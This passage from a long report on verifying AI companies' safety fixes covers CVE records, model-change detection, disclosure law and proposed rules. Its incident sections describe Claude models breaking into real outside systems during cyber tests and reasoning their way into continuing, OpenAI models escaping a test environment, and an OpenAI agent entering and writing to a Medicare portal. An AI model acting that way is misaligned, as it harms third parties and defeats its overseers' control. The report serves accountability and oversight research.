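The match is less clear for version 1.0.120. Its changelog entry mentions a flaw that let someone bypass "Bash tool permission checks". Akaoma's *anthropic CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics*, a list of CVE records, includes CVE-2025-59829, which Anthropic fixed in the same version. That flaw let Claude Code use a symbolic link to open a file the user had blocked. The two entries may describe the same flaw, since both concern permission checks, but the CVE description doesn't mention Bash. Only Anthropic can confirm the match.

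AI tools make similar mistakes. In *Favia*, Storhaug, Sun and Li (2026) built an agent that reads a CVE record and looks for the code change that fixed the flaw. It found up to 98% of the fixes, but over 85% of its errors came from superficial resemblance or from misunderstanding the flaw's cause. Adversa AI may have made the same kind of error when it matched its deny-rule flaw to a line about PowerShell. Storhaug and colleagues also found that tests of such tools can be much too easy. Accuracy scores were as much as 95% higher when the wrong answers were random changes from a project instead of changes that resembled the fix.

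Developers often spread one fix over several code changes, according to research cited in *Beyond a Single Commit* (2026), so a researcher may also have to match one fix to several changes. A changelog may describe each of those changes or none of them. The researcher has to decide whether to count flaws, code changes or changelog lines, and then use the same unit throughout.

Outsiders can also miss a match because the record appears late, as it did for gVisor. Anthropic fixed CVE-2025-59536 and CVE-2026-24052 in Claude Code 1.0.111. The first got its CVE record on 3 October 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026, so a count in December would have wrongly listed the second as unrecorded. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) describes a group of flaws whose records appeared an average of 756 days after the fix, although the researchers had deliberately looked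 for slow cases. Any count of missing advisories should therefore give a cut-off date and either leave out the most recent fixes or count them separately.

### Detecting changes in a hosted model

Outsiders can't download a hosted model, but they can send it the same prompt every hour and check whether its answers change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect changes. When a model writes, it gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and some companies let programmers see the logarithms of the highest of these. These values reveal much more than the words of the answer, because a small change to the model may shift its probabilities without changing what it writes.

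The method has four steps:

1. Send the prompt "x" many times and request one token of output with its log probabilities.
2. Do the same later, and average the values for each token in each period.
3. Calculate the average difference, S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|, where n is the number of tokens, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the earlier and later averages for token i.
4. Mix the answers from both periods, split them at random many times, and calculate S for each split. If random splits rarely produce an S as large as the real one, the service has probably changed.

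The comparison is necessary because the values fluctuate slightly even when nobody has touched the model.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the log-probability method on 290 altered copies of five small open models. Given one changed and one unchanged model, it would give the changed one the higher score about 91.5% of the time. The figure was 87.8% for a test of 100 algebra questions and 67.0% for a comparison of longer written answers. The difference between the first two results could be chance, but hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with log probabilities and $332 with the algebra questions.

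They then watched 189 services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, though it is unknown how many were real. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and two declined to give details, though one of those said it made changes regularly. The researchers used a very strict threshold to avoid false alarms, so they may have missed small changes.

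The method reacts in the same way to new hardware, a new system prompt and retraining, so a detected change isn't necessarily a safety fix, or even a change to the model. It is most useful for deciding when to repeat a safety test. It can also cast doubt on a company's claim. If a company announces that it retrained a model on Tuesday but the log probabilities stay the same all week, the new version probably hasn't reached that service. If the company added a separate filter instead, the answer to "x" might never change.

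Coverage is the main weakness of this kind of monitoring. Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes one-token checks impossible there. A provider could also recognise the monitoring prompt and keep its answer constant. The monitored services are for programmers and may behave differently from the consumer app. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which someone changed the system prompt of Grok on X. Monitoring xAI's service for programmers could have missed all three.

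For services that return only text, *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a way to detect a provider that secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model. The method looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. Honest providers also change settings that affect the wording, so the method has to tolerate shifts in all the answers together.

### Estimating the fixes missing from both lists

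Outsiders can match two lists of fixes to find those that appear in only one. Under certain conditions, they can also estimate how many appear in neither. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

Take a company with 40 safety fixes in its changelog and 25 in its advisories, 10 of which appear in both. These numbers are invented. The changelog contains 10 of the 25 fixes that have advisories, or 40%. If it contains the same share of all the other fixes, its 40 fixes are 40% of the total:

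total ≈ 40 × 25 / 10 = 100

The two lists together contain 40 + 25 − 10 = 55 different fixes, so about 45 are missing from both.

Even if the assumption holds, an overlap of ten is small enough that chance could easily have made it seven or thirteen. A standard correction for small samples gives a total of 96, with a 95% range of roughly 60 to 130. Matching errors matter just as much. If the researcher missed two of twelve true matches, the estimate of 100 should have been 83.

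The assumption often fails, which can make the estimate too low or too high. The estimate is too low if serious flaws tend to appear in both lists. Suppose 20 of 100 fixes are serious and have a 90% chance of appearing in each list, while the other 80 have a 10% chance. Each list would contain about 26 fixes, and about 17 would appear in both. The formula would then give a total of 40 instead of 100, because it would miss most of the minor fixes.

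If a company records fixes on one list instead of the other, the estimate is too high. Staff might leave a fix out of the changelog because it already has an advisory, as may have happened with CVE-2025-58764. If this habit reduced the overlap in the first example to five, the formula would give an estimate of 200 fixes, even if the company had made only the 60 on its lists.

The method doesn't give a usable estimate for Claude Code. At most four advisories are recent enough to match Pik's thirty-odd changelog fixes, and none clearly does. A fifth seemed recent enough, but Akaoma's copy of its CVE record, CVE-2026-35603, lists version 2.1.75 as the fix, which is too early. With no matches, the formula divides by zero. One match would give an estimate of about 120 fixes, and four would give 30.

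A better second list would come from outside the company, for example from a research team that compared releases and recorded every repair it found. The company's habits would not shape that list, though some repairs are easier to find than others. No pair of lists can account for fixes that could not have appeared in either, such as an unannounced change to a hosted filter.

### Why CVE counts don't rank companies by safety

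In spring 2026, Akaoma listed 27 CVE records for Anthropic, while its *openai CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* listed one for OpenAI. A reader could easily conclude from these counts that OpenAI's products were much safer.

The totals are unreliable. *Anthropic — Vulnerabilities & Security Advisories* listed 8 records for Anthropic in April, and *Anthropic Vulnerabilities*, a page on a different site, listed 39 in August. The second site also has two pages for Claude Code, one for each spelling of the vendor's name. *Anthropics claude-code Vulnerabilities* lists 34 records and *Anthropic claude code Vulnerabilities* lists 26.

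Checking individual CVE records gives higher minimums for both companies. Akaoma's 27 omit the empty-list flaw and CVE-2025-52882, a flaw in Claude Code from June 2025, so Anthropic had at least 29 by 12 May 2026. OpenAI had at least three by the end of March: one each for ChatGPT, its web agent Operator and Codex. By September it had at least seven. The additions include the Codex flaw from Pwn2Own, the one that the GCVE database lists as CVE-2025-61260, and two more recent ones:

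- MITRE's *CVE-2026-14898* (2026) describes how hidden instructions could make the Codex app for Mac request a remote image. OpenAI assigned the number itself.
- CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-19592* describes how a prepared project folder could make Codex run an attacker's program outside its sandbox.

Not every site had caught up. In July 2026, cve.yack.one still showed two records for OpenAI, neither of them for Codex.

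These counts are minimums. For a complete count, a researcher would need to download the CVE Program's list, search it for every spelling of the company's name and for each of its products, and read the results to remove false matches. Searching only for CVE numbers that OpenAI assigned would miss flaws in its products that another CNA recorded.

Even with a perfect count, outsiders couldn't rank the companies. OpenAI's policy excludes flaws that its own staff find and, generally, server-side issues. Of Akaoma's 27 records for Anthropic, 25 concern Claude Code, a program that people install and take apart. Its only record for OpenAI concerns Operator, which ran on OpenAI's servers. The number of users and releases and the size of the bounty also affect how many flaws people find.

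Counts also depend on how hard people look for flaws. The CVE count for the open-source software that Anthropic searches went up when Claude started reading it, even though the software hadn't become less safe.

A fairer comparison would run the same attacks on both companies' products over the same months. Researchers could also compare how long each company takes to fix a reported flaw, or how many of each company's flaws have been exploited. *Anthropic Vulnerabilities* shows only one of Anthropic's 39 flaws as appearing in CISA's catalogue of flaws known to have been exploited. Researchers can't use Akaoma's severity scores, because the site shows 0 for all 27 records, including CVE-2025-58764, which GitHub rated 8.7.

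### What only the company can search

Some failures leave no evidence in any public record, release or hosted service. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of its own past tests for similar incidents and published what it found on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

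Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, which it grouped into three incidents, a model had broken into an outside organisation's real systems. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets, and Anthropic had told them they had no internet access. A mistake in the setup, which Anthropic ran with a partner, Irregular, had left the connection open.

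The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and nobody had noticed it before the review. Anthropic started the review on 23 July and found all three incidents by the next day, so the evidence was not hard to find once someone looked. Anthropic was able to reach two of the three victims, and neither had detected the attack. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler pointed out that the company that caused the harm held the main evidence and examined it only after another company's disclosure.

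The review missed a set of test runs, which Anthropic discovered in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. These runs included a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further incident as serious as the four.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models seemed to believe that everything was simulated. After experiments on the three original incidents, it concluded in September that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Anthropic replayed the run of one model, Claude Mythos 5, with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model usually carried on, and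 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Closing the internet connection would be a sufficient fix if the July explanation were complete, but not if the models' behaviour was also at fault. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. This is a large improvement, but much of the problem remains, and Anthropic warns that the simulation may not predict what the models would do on real systems.

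Anthropic published all of this itself, including its mistakes, so the episode should not be treated as concealment. But nobody outside the company could have produced the first count or corrected it. Sharing records with METR, an outside organisation, helped even before METR had examined them, because Anthropic had to work out which records it had.

### What researchers, auditors and regulators can infer

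A missing record is stronger evidence that no fix was made when a company's records cover more of its fixes. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a company fixed a certain flaw, then finds no advisory for it. If advisories cover 91% of fixes, as in Anthropic's May 2026 figures for open-source projects, the chance that the company made the fix drops to about 8%. If they cover 13%, the most that four advisories could cover of Pik's thirty-odd fixes, it drops only to about 47%.

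| | Researchers | Auditors | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| A record exists | The company acknowledged a problem. Its version, date and severity are claims to test | Machines with older versions may have been exposed, so check what ran and when | The company knew of the problem by the date of the record |
| No record exists | Little, unless coverage is known | "No known flaws" is a fair description of the product, "no flaws" is not | Neither safety nor concealment; the company may have found nothing or had no duty to publish |
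| Records conflict | One may be wrong, or they may describe different flaws. Report both until a test settles it | Assume the later fixed version and the longer exposure | The company owes an explanation, but a conflict alone doesn't prove deceit |

Different outsiders should ask for different evidence. To repeat a check, researchers need the old release, the test prompts, the number of attempts and failures before and after the fix, and the date someone first reported the problem. They should ask other researchers for the same kind of evidence. If Pik published his full list of fixes and his rule for choosing them, someone else could repeat the count.

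Auditors can often get confidential material, so they should ask for the company's internal list of fixes, including those for flaws that staff found. They can pick fixes at random and trace each one from the first report through the code change to the release and the retest. If the internal list is complete, this measures coverage directly and makes the two-list estimate unnecessary. Auditors who work for a customer should also check the contract. Lowenstein Sandler recommends asking whether suppliers must give notice of incidents that begin in their systems and reach the customer's.

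How much an auditor's report can establish depends on the auditor's access, and two METR reports on Anthropic show how to describe that access, although neither is about safety fixes. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they relied solely on a report Anthropic had written and that Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had much deeper access, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative. METR says so at the top and lists what it could not discuss. The unredacted review therefore rests on less evidence than the heavily redacted one, so a reader who judged them by redactions alone would place more trust in the report with less evidence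 behind it.

Regulators should ask what a company searched as well as what it found. For a failure on public roads, such as Waymo's, they should ask how many stopped buses the cars encountered and how many they passed illegally. For a review of old records, they should ask how the company chose the records, which ones it left out and whether anyone has tested the search on a known case. If a regulator had asked Anthropic on 30 July how many incidents it had found, the honest answer would have been three. Asking how the company had picked the 141,006 runs might have led to the fourth incident.

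## What does the law require companies to disclose?

No law now in force in the European Union or the United States requires an AI company to publish every safety fix. The CVE rules bind only organisations that chose to become CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs). Most of the laws that do apply are about harm that has already happened, and companies usually send the required reports to an office that doesn't publish them. The broadest duty to publish fixes is in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and starts on 11 December 2027.

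| Law | Who is covered | What triggers the duty | Deadline | Who receives it | Does the public see it? | Penalty for a false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reports (since 11 September 2026) | Makers of software and connected devices | An exploited flaw or a severe incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | A national response team and the EU cybersecurity agency | Usually only affected users | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover if it breaches the reporting duty |
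| EU Cyber Resilience Act, publication (from 11 December 2027) | The same makers | A security update that fixes a flaw | When the update is available, with a limited delay allowed | Everyone | Yes | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office | No | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
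| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Only anonymised totals | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Only the office's annual report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for large developers |
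| US securities rules | Listed companies | A cybersecurity incident that matters to investors | Four business days after the company decides that it does | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Yes | Civil penalties and investor lawsuits |
| US vehicle safety law | Vehicle makers | A safety defect | Five working days after the maker identifies it as one | The road safety regulator, NHTSA | Yes | Fines, and prison in the worst cases |

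### Exploited flaws under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers software and devices that companies supply commercially in the EU, if they connect to other devices or a network. Makers must report a flaw if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it in someone's system without permission. They must also report severe incidents, such as those that let malicious code into the product or threaten its ability to protect sensitive data.

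The company reports in three stages, counted from when it becomes aware of the problem:

1. Within 24 hours it sends an early warning.
2. Within 72 hours it describes the general nature of the problem and what it and its users can do.
3. It then sends a final report. For an exploited flaw, this is due 14 days after a remedy is available. For a severe incident, it is due a month after the second report.

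The reports go through one online platform to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The company must also inform affected users, but according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, it can do so without a public announcement. The CSIRT can tell the public about a severe incident or require the company to do so. ENISA adds an exploited flaw to the EU's public database only if it is already publicly known and the company agrees.

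Regulators will find the 24-hour deadline hard to check. The 24 hours start when a company becomes aware of the problem, and the European Commission considers it aware once an initial assessment gives it reasonable certainty. The reporting platform that opened in September doesn't record when a company became aware of an exploited flaw, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) on cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law. The company has to prove the timing from its own files.

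A company that gives misleading answers to a market regulator's questions can face a fine of up to €5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover. The clause setting this fine doesn't mention reports to the response teams, but a company that files a false report has arguably failed to report at all, which would raise the maximum fine to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover.

### Would a silent fix in a coding agent be caught?

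The rules now in force would not require Anthropic to report a serious flaw in Claude Code that its staff found and fixed without telling anyone, if there was no sign that anyone had exploited it. Addleshaw Goddard explains that a flaw doesn't trigger a report by itself, "however serious". According to cyberresilienceact.eu, patching a flaw before anyone exploits it is part of a company's ordinary handling of vulnerabilities. A researcher's demonstration on their own machine doesn't count as exploitation either.

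The reporting duty therefore covers very few of the flaws in public catalogues. In August 2026, CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws appeared to include only one of Anthropic's.

The duty that starts in December 2027 is much broader. Once a security update is available, the maker must publish a description of the flaw, its severity and effects, the affected product and what users should do. The law makes no exception for minor flaws or for flaws that staff found, which OpenAI's CVE policy leaves out. The maker may delay publication in justified cases, but only until users have had a chance to install the update. It must also send an advisory message with each security update and, where technically feasible, ship security updates separately from new features.

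These rules would have required Anthropic to name Claude Code as well as the library in its record of the sandbox's empty-list flaw, because users must be able to tell which product is affected. They would also have required a public notice about the host-name flaw.

However, products already on the EU market before 11 December 2027 fall under these rules only if their makers substantially modify them afterwards. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a later version of a program counts as newly placed on the market only if it is a substantial modification. Anthropic could therefore argue in 2028 that Claude Code is still the product it launched in 2025 and so falls outside these rules.

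That argument probably won't last long for a program that gains features every week. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, on the Commission's July 2026 guidance, gives examples of updates that may count as substantial modifications, such as one that adds interfaces reachable from outside in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee. But Orrick reports that the maker of an older product doesn't have to bring all of it into compliance after a substantial modification. Anthropic and a regulator could then disagree about whether a flaw was in the new part or the old one. The Commission's guidance isn't binding, so the courts may have to decide.

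The reporting duty has no such exemption. It covers older products, even ones that the maker no longer supports.

### Hosted services

The Cyber Resilience Act covers installed apps and any remote processing that the maker designed and the app needs to work. The European Union's text gives the example of a phone app that depends on the maker's database. The Act normally doesn't cover web applications that people use only through a browser.

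On this reading, the servers that run the model for Claude Code are part of the product, because the agent can't work without them. The same would be true of the servers behind ChatGPT's phone app. If OpenAI offered ChatGPT only through a browser, those servers would usually fall outside the law.

A company probably must disclose server-side fixes, though the law is less clear about these. It defines a product to include its remote processing, and it requires information about fixed flaws. But the duty to disclose begins when a security update "has been made available", and a company could argue that repairing its own servers doesn't make anything available to users.

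Many behavioural fixes fall outside the law wherever the model runs, because a vulnerability has to be something that a cyber threat can exploit. An agent that leaks data when it follows hidden instructions easily fits that definition, but a model that flatters its users doesn't.

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since August 2025 the provider of such a model has had to track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. An incident is serious if it leads to one of four outcomes:

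- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act doesn't specify how many days companies have to report an incident, but a voluntary code of practice does. Signatories agree to send a first report within 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for the other kinds of harm. They also agree to send a final report within 60 days of the incident being resolved. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, xAI signed its safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

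The Commission has been able to fine these providers since August 2026, including for incorrect or misleading answers to its requests. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those aren't enough. Under EU implementing rules, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access to the model and its source code. That would let it retest a behavioural fix, although the Act doesn't require it to publish the result.

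A July 2026 amendment goes further for one kind of unsafe behaviour. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bans AI systems that foreseeably produce intimate images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or others report. The safeguards must "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the problem, so a company in xAI's position would need evidence that its fix worked. The explanation of the ban doesn't mention publishing that evidence.

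### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

The bar for an incident report is high. A critical safety incident is one of these:

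- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

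A risk is "catastrophic" here if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. None of the Claude Code flaws comes close to this threshold. SB 53 also exempts the reports from California's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised summary each year.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements, but only on a few subjects. A frontier developer may not make such statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make them about whether it follows its own published safety framework. A false claim to have fixed a weakness that helped people make biological weapons could break the rule on catastrophic risk. X's announcement about Grok's image editing could not have broken it, even if false, because the law's definition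 of catastrophic risk doesn't cover undressing people in photographs. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, so some behavioural fixes may appear there. Developers can redact the report to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe the redactions where possible. They must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later compare it with the published version.

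Since amendments in early 2026, New York's RAISE Act has closely followed California's definitions. The main difference is that companies must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. The act does not apply until January 2027, so no company has had to file under it yet.

### Misleading claims and the Google+ case

More general laws cover false statements on any subject. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers about anything that matters to their decisions, including a product's security. The law against deception doesn't generally require companies to announce fixes, so a company that publishes nothing is usually at less legal risk than one that publishes a false notice, unless its silence makes its other statements misleading.

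In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed private profile data for about three years. It fixed the flaw but didn't tell users. Google's legal and policy staff had warned in an internal memo that disclosure would attract regulators' attention. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. The Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw that October, and shareholders sued over the failure to disclose it.

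In June 2021 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed the claims about the quarterly reports to proceed. Alphabet had described security failures as something that might happen, when one already had. Fixing the flaw was not enough to defeat the claim, because the exposure could still damage trust in the company. The court rejected claims based on Alphabet's vaguer promises about privacy. It was deciding only whether the lawsuit could continue, not whether Alphabet had committed fraud. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

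This undisclosed server-side fix became very expensive for Alphabet, but the shareholders had a case because of what the company told investors. Few security fixes are important enough to affect a share price, so a company that doesn't disclose an ordinary sandbox flaw faces little risk under securities law.

### Vehicle recalls: a remote fix still needs a public filing

American vehicle law, by contrast, requires a maker to file a report with NHTSA within five working days of deciding that a defect poses an unreasonable risk to safety. NHTSA publishes the report, which describes the defect and the remedy, the number of vehicles affected, the estimated share that have the defect, and the events that led to the decision. The maker must then notify owners and report how many vehicles it has repaired. These requirements apply even if the maker can repair every car overnight by remote update.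 Waymo filed such a report for its recall over school buses.

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, pressed Tesla on this point in 2021. In August it opened an investigation into Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, after 11 crashes at scenes where emergency vehicles were working. In September Tesla sent its cars an update that helped Autopilot recognise flashing emergency lights in the dark, but did not file a recall notice. On 12 October NHTSA wrote to Tesla that a maker which uses a remote update to reduce a safety defect must also file a recall notice. It asked whether Tesla intended to file one and, if not, what its legal and technical reasons were.

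Tesla could argue that the update was an improvement and that the cars had no defect. An AI company can make a similar argument when it announces a fix as a new feature. The difference is that NHTSA could demand an explanation from Tesla and order a recall if it disagreed.

Later that month Tesla did recall nearly 12,000 cars for a different fault, after a test version of its driving software caused false collision warnings and unexpected braking. It had already sent out a repair. In December 2023 it recalled more than two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks that drivers were paying attention, again by remote update. NHTSA opened an inquiry in April 2024 into whether that repair worked, partly because repaired cars had crashed. The public filing recorded what Tesla said it had fixed and when, so anyone could check the claim, and NHTSA had the power to investigate it.

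The system still depends on the maker or the regulator to recognise a defect. It is also easier to apply to cars, since a defect in a car means a risk of physical injury. A flaw that exposes passwords doesn't fit that test, so lawmakers would have to choose another threshold for it.

### A timing example: the Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model researching healthcare costs got into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The model submitted commands on the portal's public reporting page, and the server executed them. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that the model saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that neither side had evidence of access to patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the model also wrote files to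 an internal server, which was still under investigation in late September.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives these dates, citing OpenAI, the Guardian and TechCrunch:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The model enters the portal |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers this while reviewing old activity after the Hugging Face incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
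| 11 September | Someone at the agency reads the email |
| 15 September | The agency informs Australia's cybersecurity authorities |
| 22 September | The agency first contacts OpenAI for details |

The email came 84 days after the access. OpenAI took about eight weeks to discover what its model had done, and the email followed nearly four weeks later. A deadline that runs from discovery would have shortened only the second period.

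On the public facts, none of the laws described here clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia:

| Law | Did it apply? |
|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | No. The flaw was in the Australian server and not in an OpenAI product, and the reporting duty began a day after the email |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably not under the Act, since none of the four serious outcomes is known to have occurred. The code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches is the closest match, but the report would have gone to the AI Office |
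| SB 53 | Apparently not. There was no known injury or catastrophic harm, and no public account describes the model deceiving OpenAI |
| RAISE Act | No. It was not yet in force |
| Australian data-breach law | No known duty for OpenAI. The duty falls on the organisation that holds the personal information, and there was no evidence that the model had reached any |

If the AI Office had considered the breach serious and the code covered this research model, OpenAI's first report would have been due around 20 August, three weeks before it emailed Services Australia. Even then, OpenAI could have complied without telling the agency whose server its model had entered. The Australian government also announced an investigation into whether the access itself was illegal.

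*Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports Albanese's complaint about OpenAI's delay. OpenAI explained that it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The Cyber Resilience Act addresses this problem by requiring a short warning first and the full explanation later, and it gives companies a dedicated place to send the warning. Services Australia checked its public inbox once a day, and after someone read the email, the agency took another 11 days to ask OpenAI for details.

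## Which disclosure rules would make safety histories checkable?

Companies could make their safety histories much easier to check by publishing a few details that their staff usually know already. Seven rules would cover most of the failures described so far:

| Rule | A failure it would repair | Who proposes it or already does it |
|---|---|---|
| Label every security fix in the changelog | Nobody can repeat Pik's count of Claude Code fixes | *Keep a Changelog*, a popular style guide, has a separate "Security" heading |
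| Publish an advisory for the product as well as the library | Claude Code users got no notice of the empty-list flaw | Aonan Guan |
| Publish advisories that programs can read | Threat feeds named different fixed versions for the host-name flaw | The standards body OASIS |
| Record server-side fixes even if users have nothing to install | Microsoft didn't tell customers about gaps in the Copilot audit log | Microsoft and Google, for critical flaws |
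| Keep a dated log of behavioural fixes, with the test and its results before and after | OpenAI published no sycophancy score for the GPT-4o version it withdrew | OpenAI, once, for ChatGPT's answers to people in distress |
| Keep old versions available for testing | Nobody can download Claude Code 2.1.88 from npm | Apple, for its AI servers |
| Name an outside arbiter for rejected reports | Cursor left a confirmed flaw unrepaired for months | The CVE Program, for refused CVE IDs |

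### Labels, advisories and old versions

A security label adds only one word to a changelog line, and leaving it out can delay patches. In February 2026 OpenAI found and fixed a flaw in Brotli, Google's library for compressing web content, according to *Brotli’s “harmless” bug just became an RCE affecting half the internet* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). Nobody flagged the fix as a security matter, so no patch shipped for eight months. The flaw turned out to be critical and also affected Python, curl and other widely used software.

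A label doesn't help if staff misjudge the flaw, as may have happened with Brotli. Companies should therefore be able to add a label later, with the date they changed their assessment.

The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), an OASIS standard, defines a format for security advisories that programs can read. Each file lists products and versions in separate fields and includes a revision history. A related format, the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX), gives a product one of four statuses for each flaw: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation.

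For the empty-list flaw, Anthropic could have published a VEX file under the library's existing CVE ID, listing Claude Code as affected from version 2.0.24 and fixed in 2.0.55. A scanner could then have flagged vulnerable installations from their Claude Code version alone. These formats don't prevent a company from entering the wrong version, but everyone who copies the file at least starts from the same version numbers.

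Records of server-side fixes should give dates instead of version numbers, because customers know when they used a service but not which version it was running. In the Copilot case, a hospital could have used the first and last days of the fault to work out which part of its audit log was unreliable. Disclosure rules should require such a record for any flaw that leaves customers with something to check.

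A company that withdraws a release for good reason, as Anthropic did with version 2.1.88, can still publish the file's hash so that a researcher with an unofficial copy can prove it is genuine. Hosted models are harder to keep available to outsiders because only the company has a copy. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That promise doesn't give outsiders access, but an auditor with access could rerun an old failure on both the old model and its replacement.

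### Reports and logs for unsafe behaviour

Most unsafe model behaviour falls outside the CVE catalogue, so it needs a reporting system of its own. Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues (2025) proposed one in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*:

- Finders would submit a standard report that gives the system and its version, the time, a description of the flaw, the policy it violates, and how severe and common it is.
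- Companies would accept reports about a broad range of flaws and give legal protection to people who test in good faith.
- A coordination centre would pass reports to every company whose product might have the same flaw.

These reports would document failures much better than social media posts do, but they can't document the fix because they come from whoever found the failure. The company would have to add the date of the fix and the results of the same test run before and after it.

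A log of behavioural fixes also needs a limit, because retraining a model changes far more answers than anyone could list. One workable rule is to log a fix only if the company accepted a report of the failure, announced the fix or withdrew a model because of the failure. This rule would cover the sycophantic GPT-4o, the o4-mini version that OpenAI withdrew and X's change to Grok.

The closest official scheme since then is the CVE Program's 2026 trial for AI companies that find flaws in other people's software. Participants must provide reproducible evidence, have a person validate each finding, and identify the product with a link to its code or download. These are good requirements for any flaw report, but the trial covers software vulnerabilities and does not catalogue unsafe outputs.

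Finders also need a way to appeal when a company rejects a report. In the CVE system for software vulnerabilities, a Root organisation can overrule a refusal to assign an ID, but there is no established equivalent for reports of unsafe AI behaviour. An arbiter wouldn't need much power. A company's bounty rules could name an outside organisation that can release the finder from confidentiality.

Anthropic already turns to outsiders when it reports a vulnerability and gets no reply. From January 2027, it will aim to bring in an external coordinator after 15 days without a reply, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). If Cursor had offered the same option to people who reported vulnerabilities to it, Mindgard could have gone to a coordinator at the end of December 2025.

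### Hash commitments

Some records need protection against later rewriting. Anthropic's dashboard of flaws in open-source software uses hash commitments for this. A hash commitment is a short published fingerprint of a hidden document, which later proves that nobody altered the document. Anthropic describes the procedure on a page about the dashboard:

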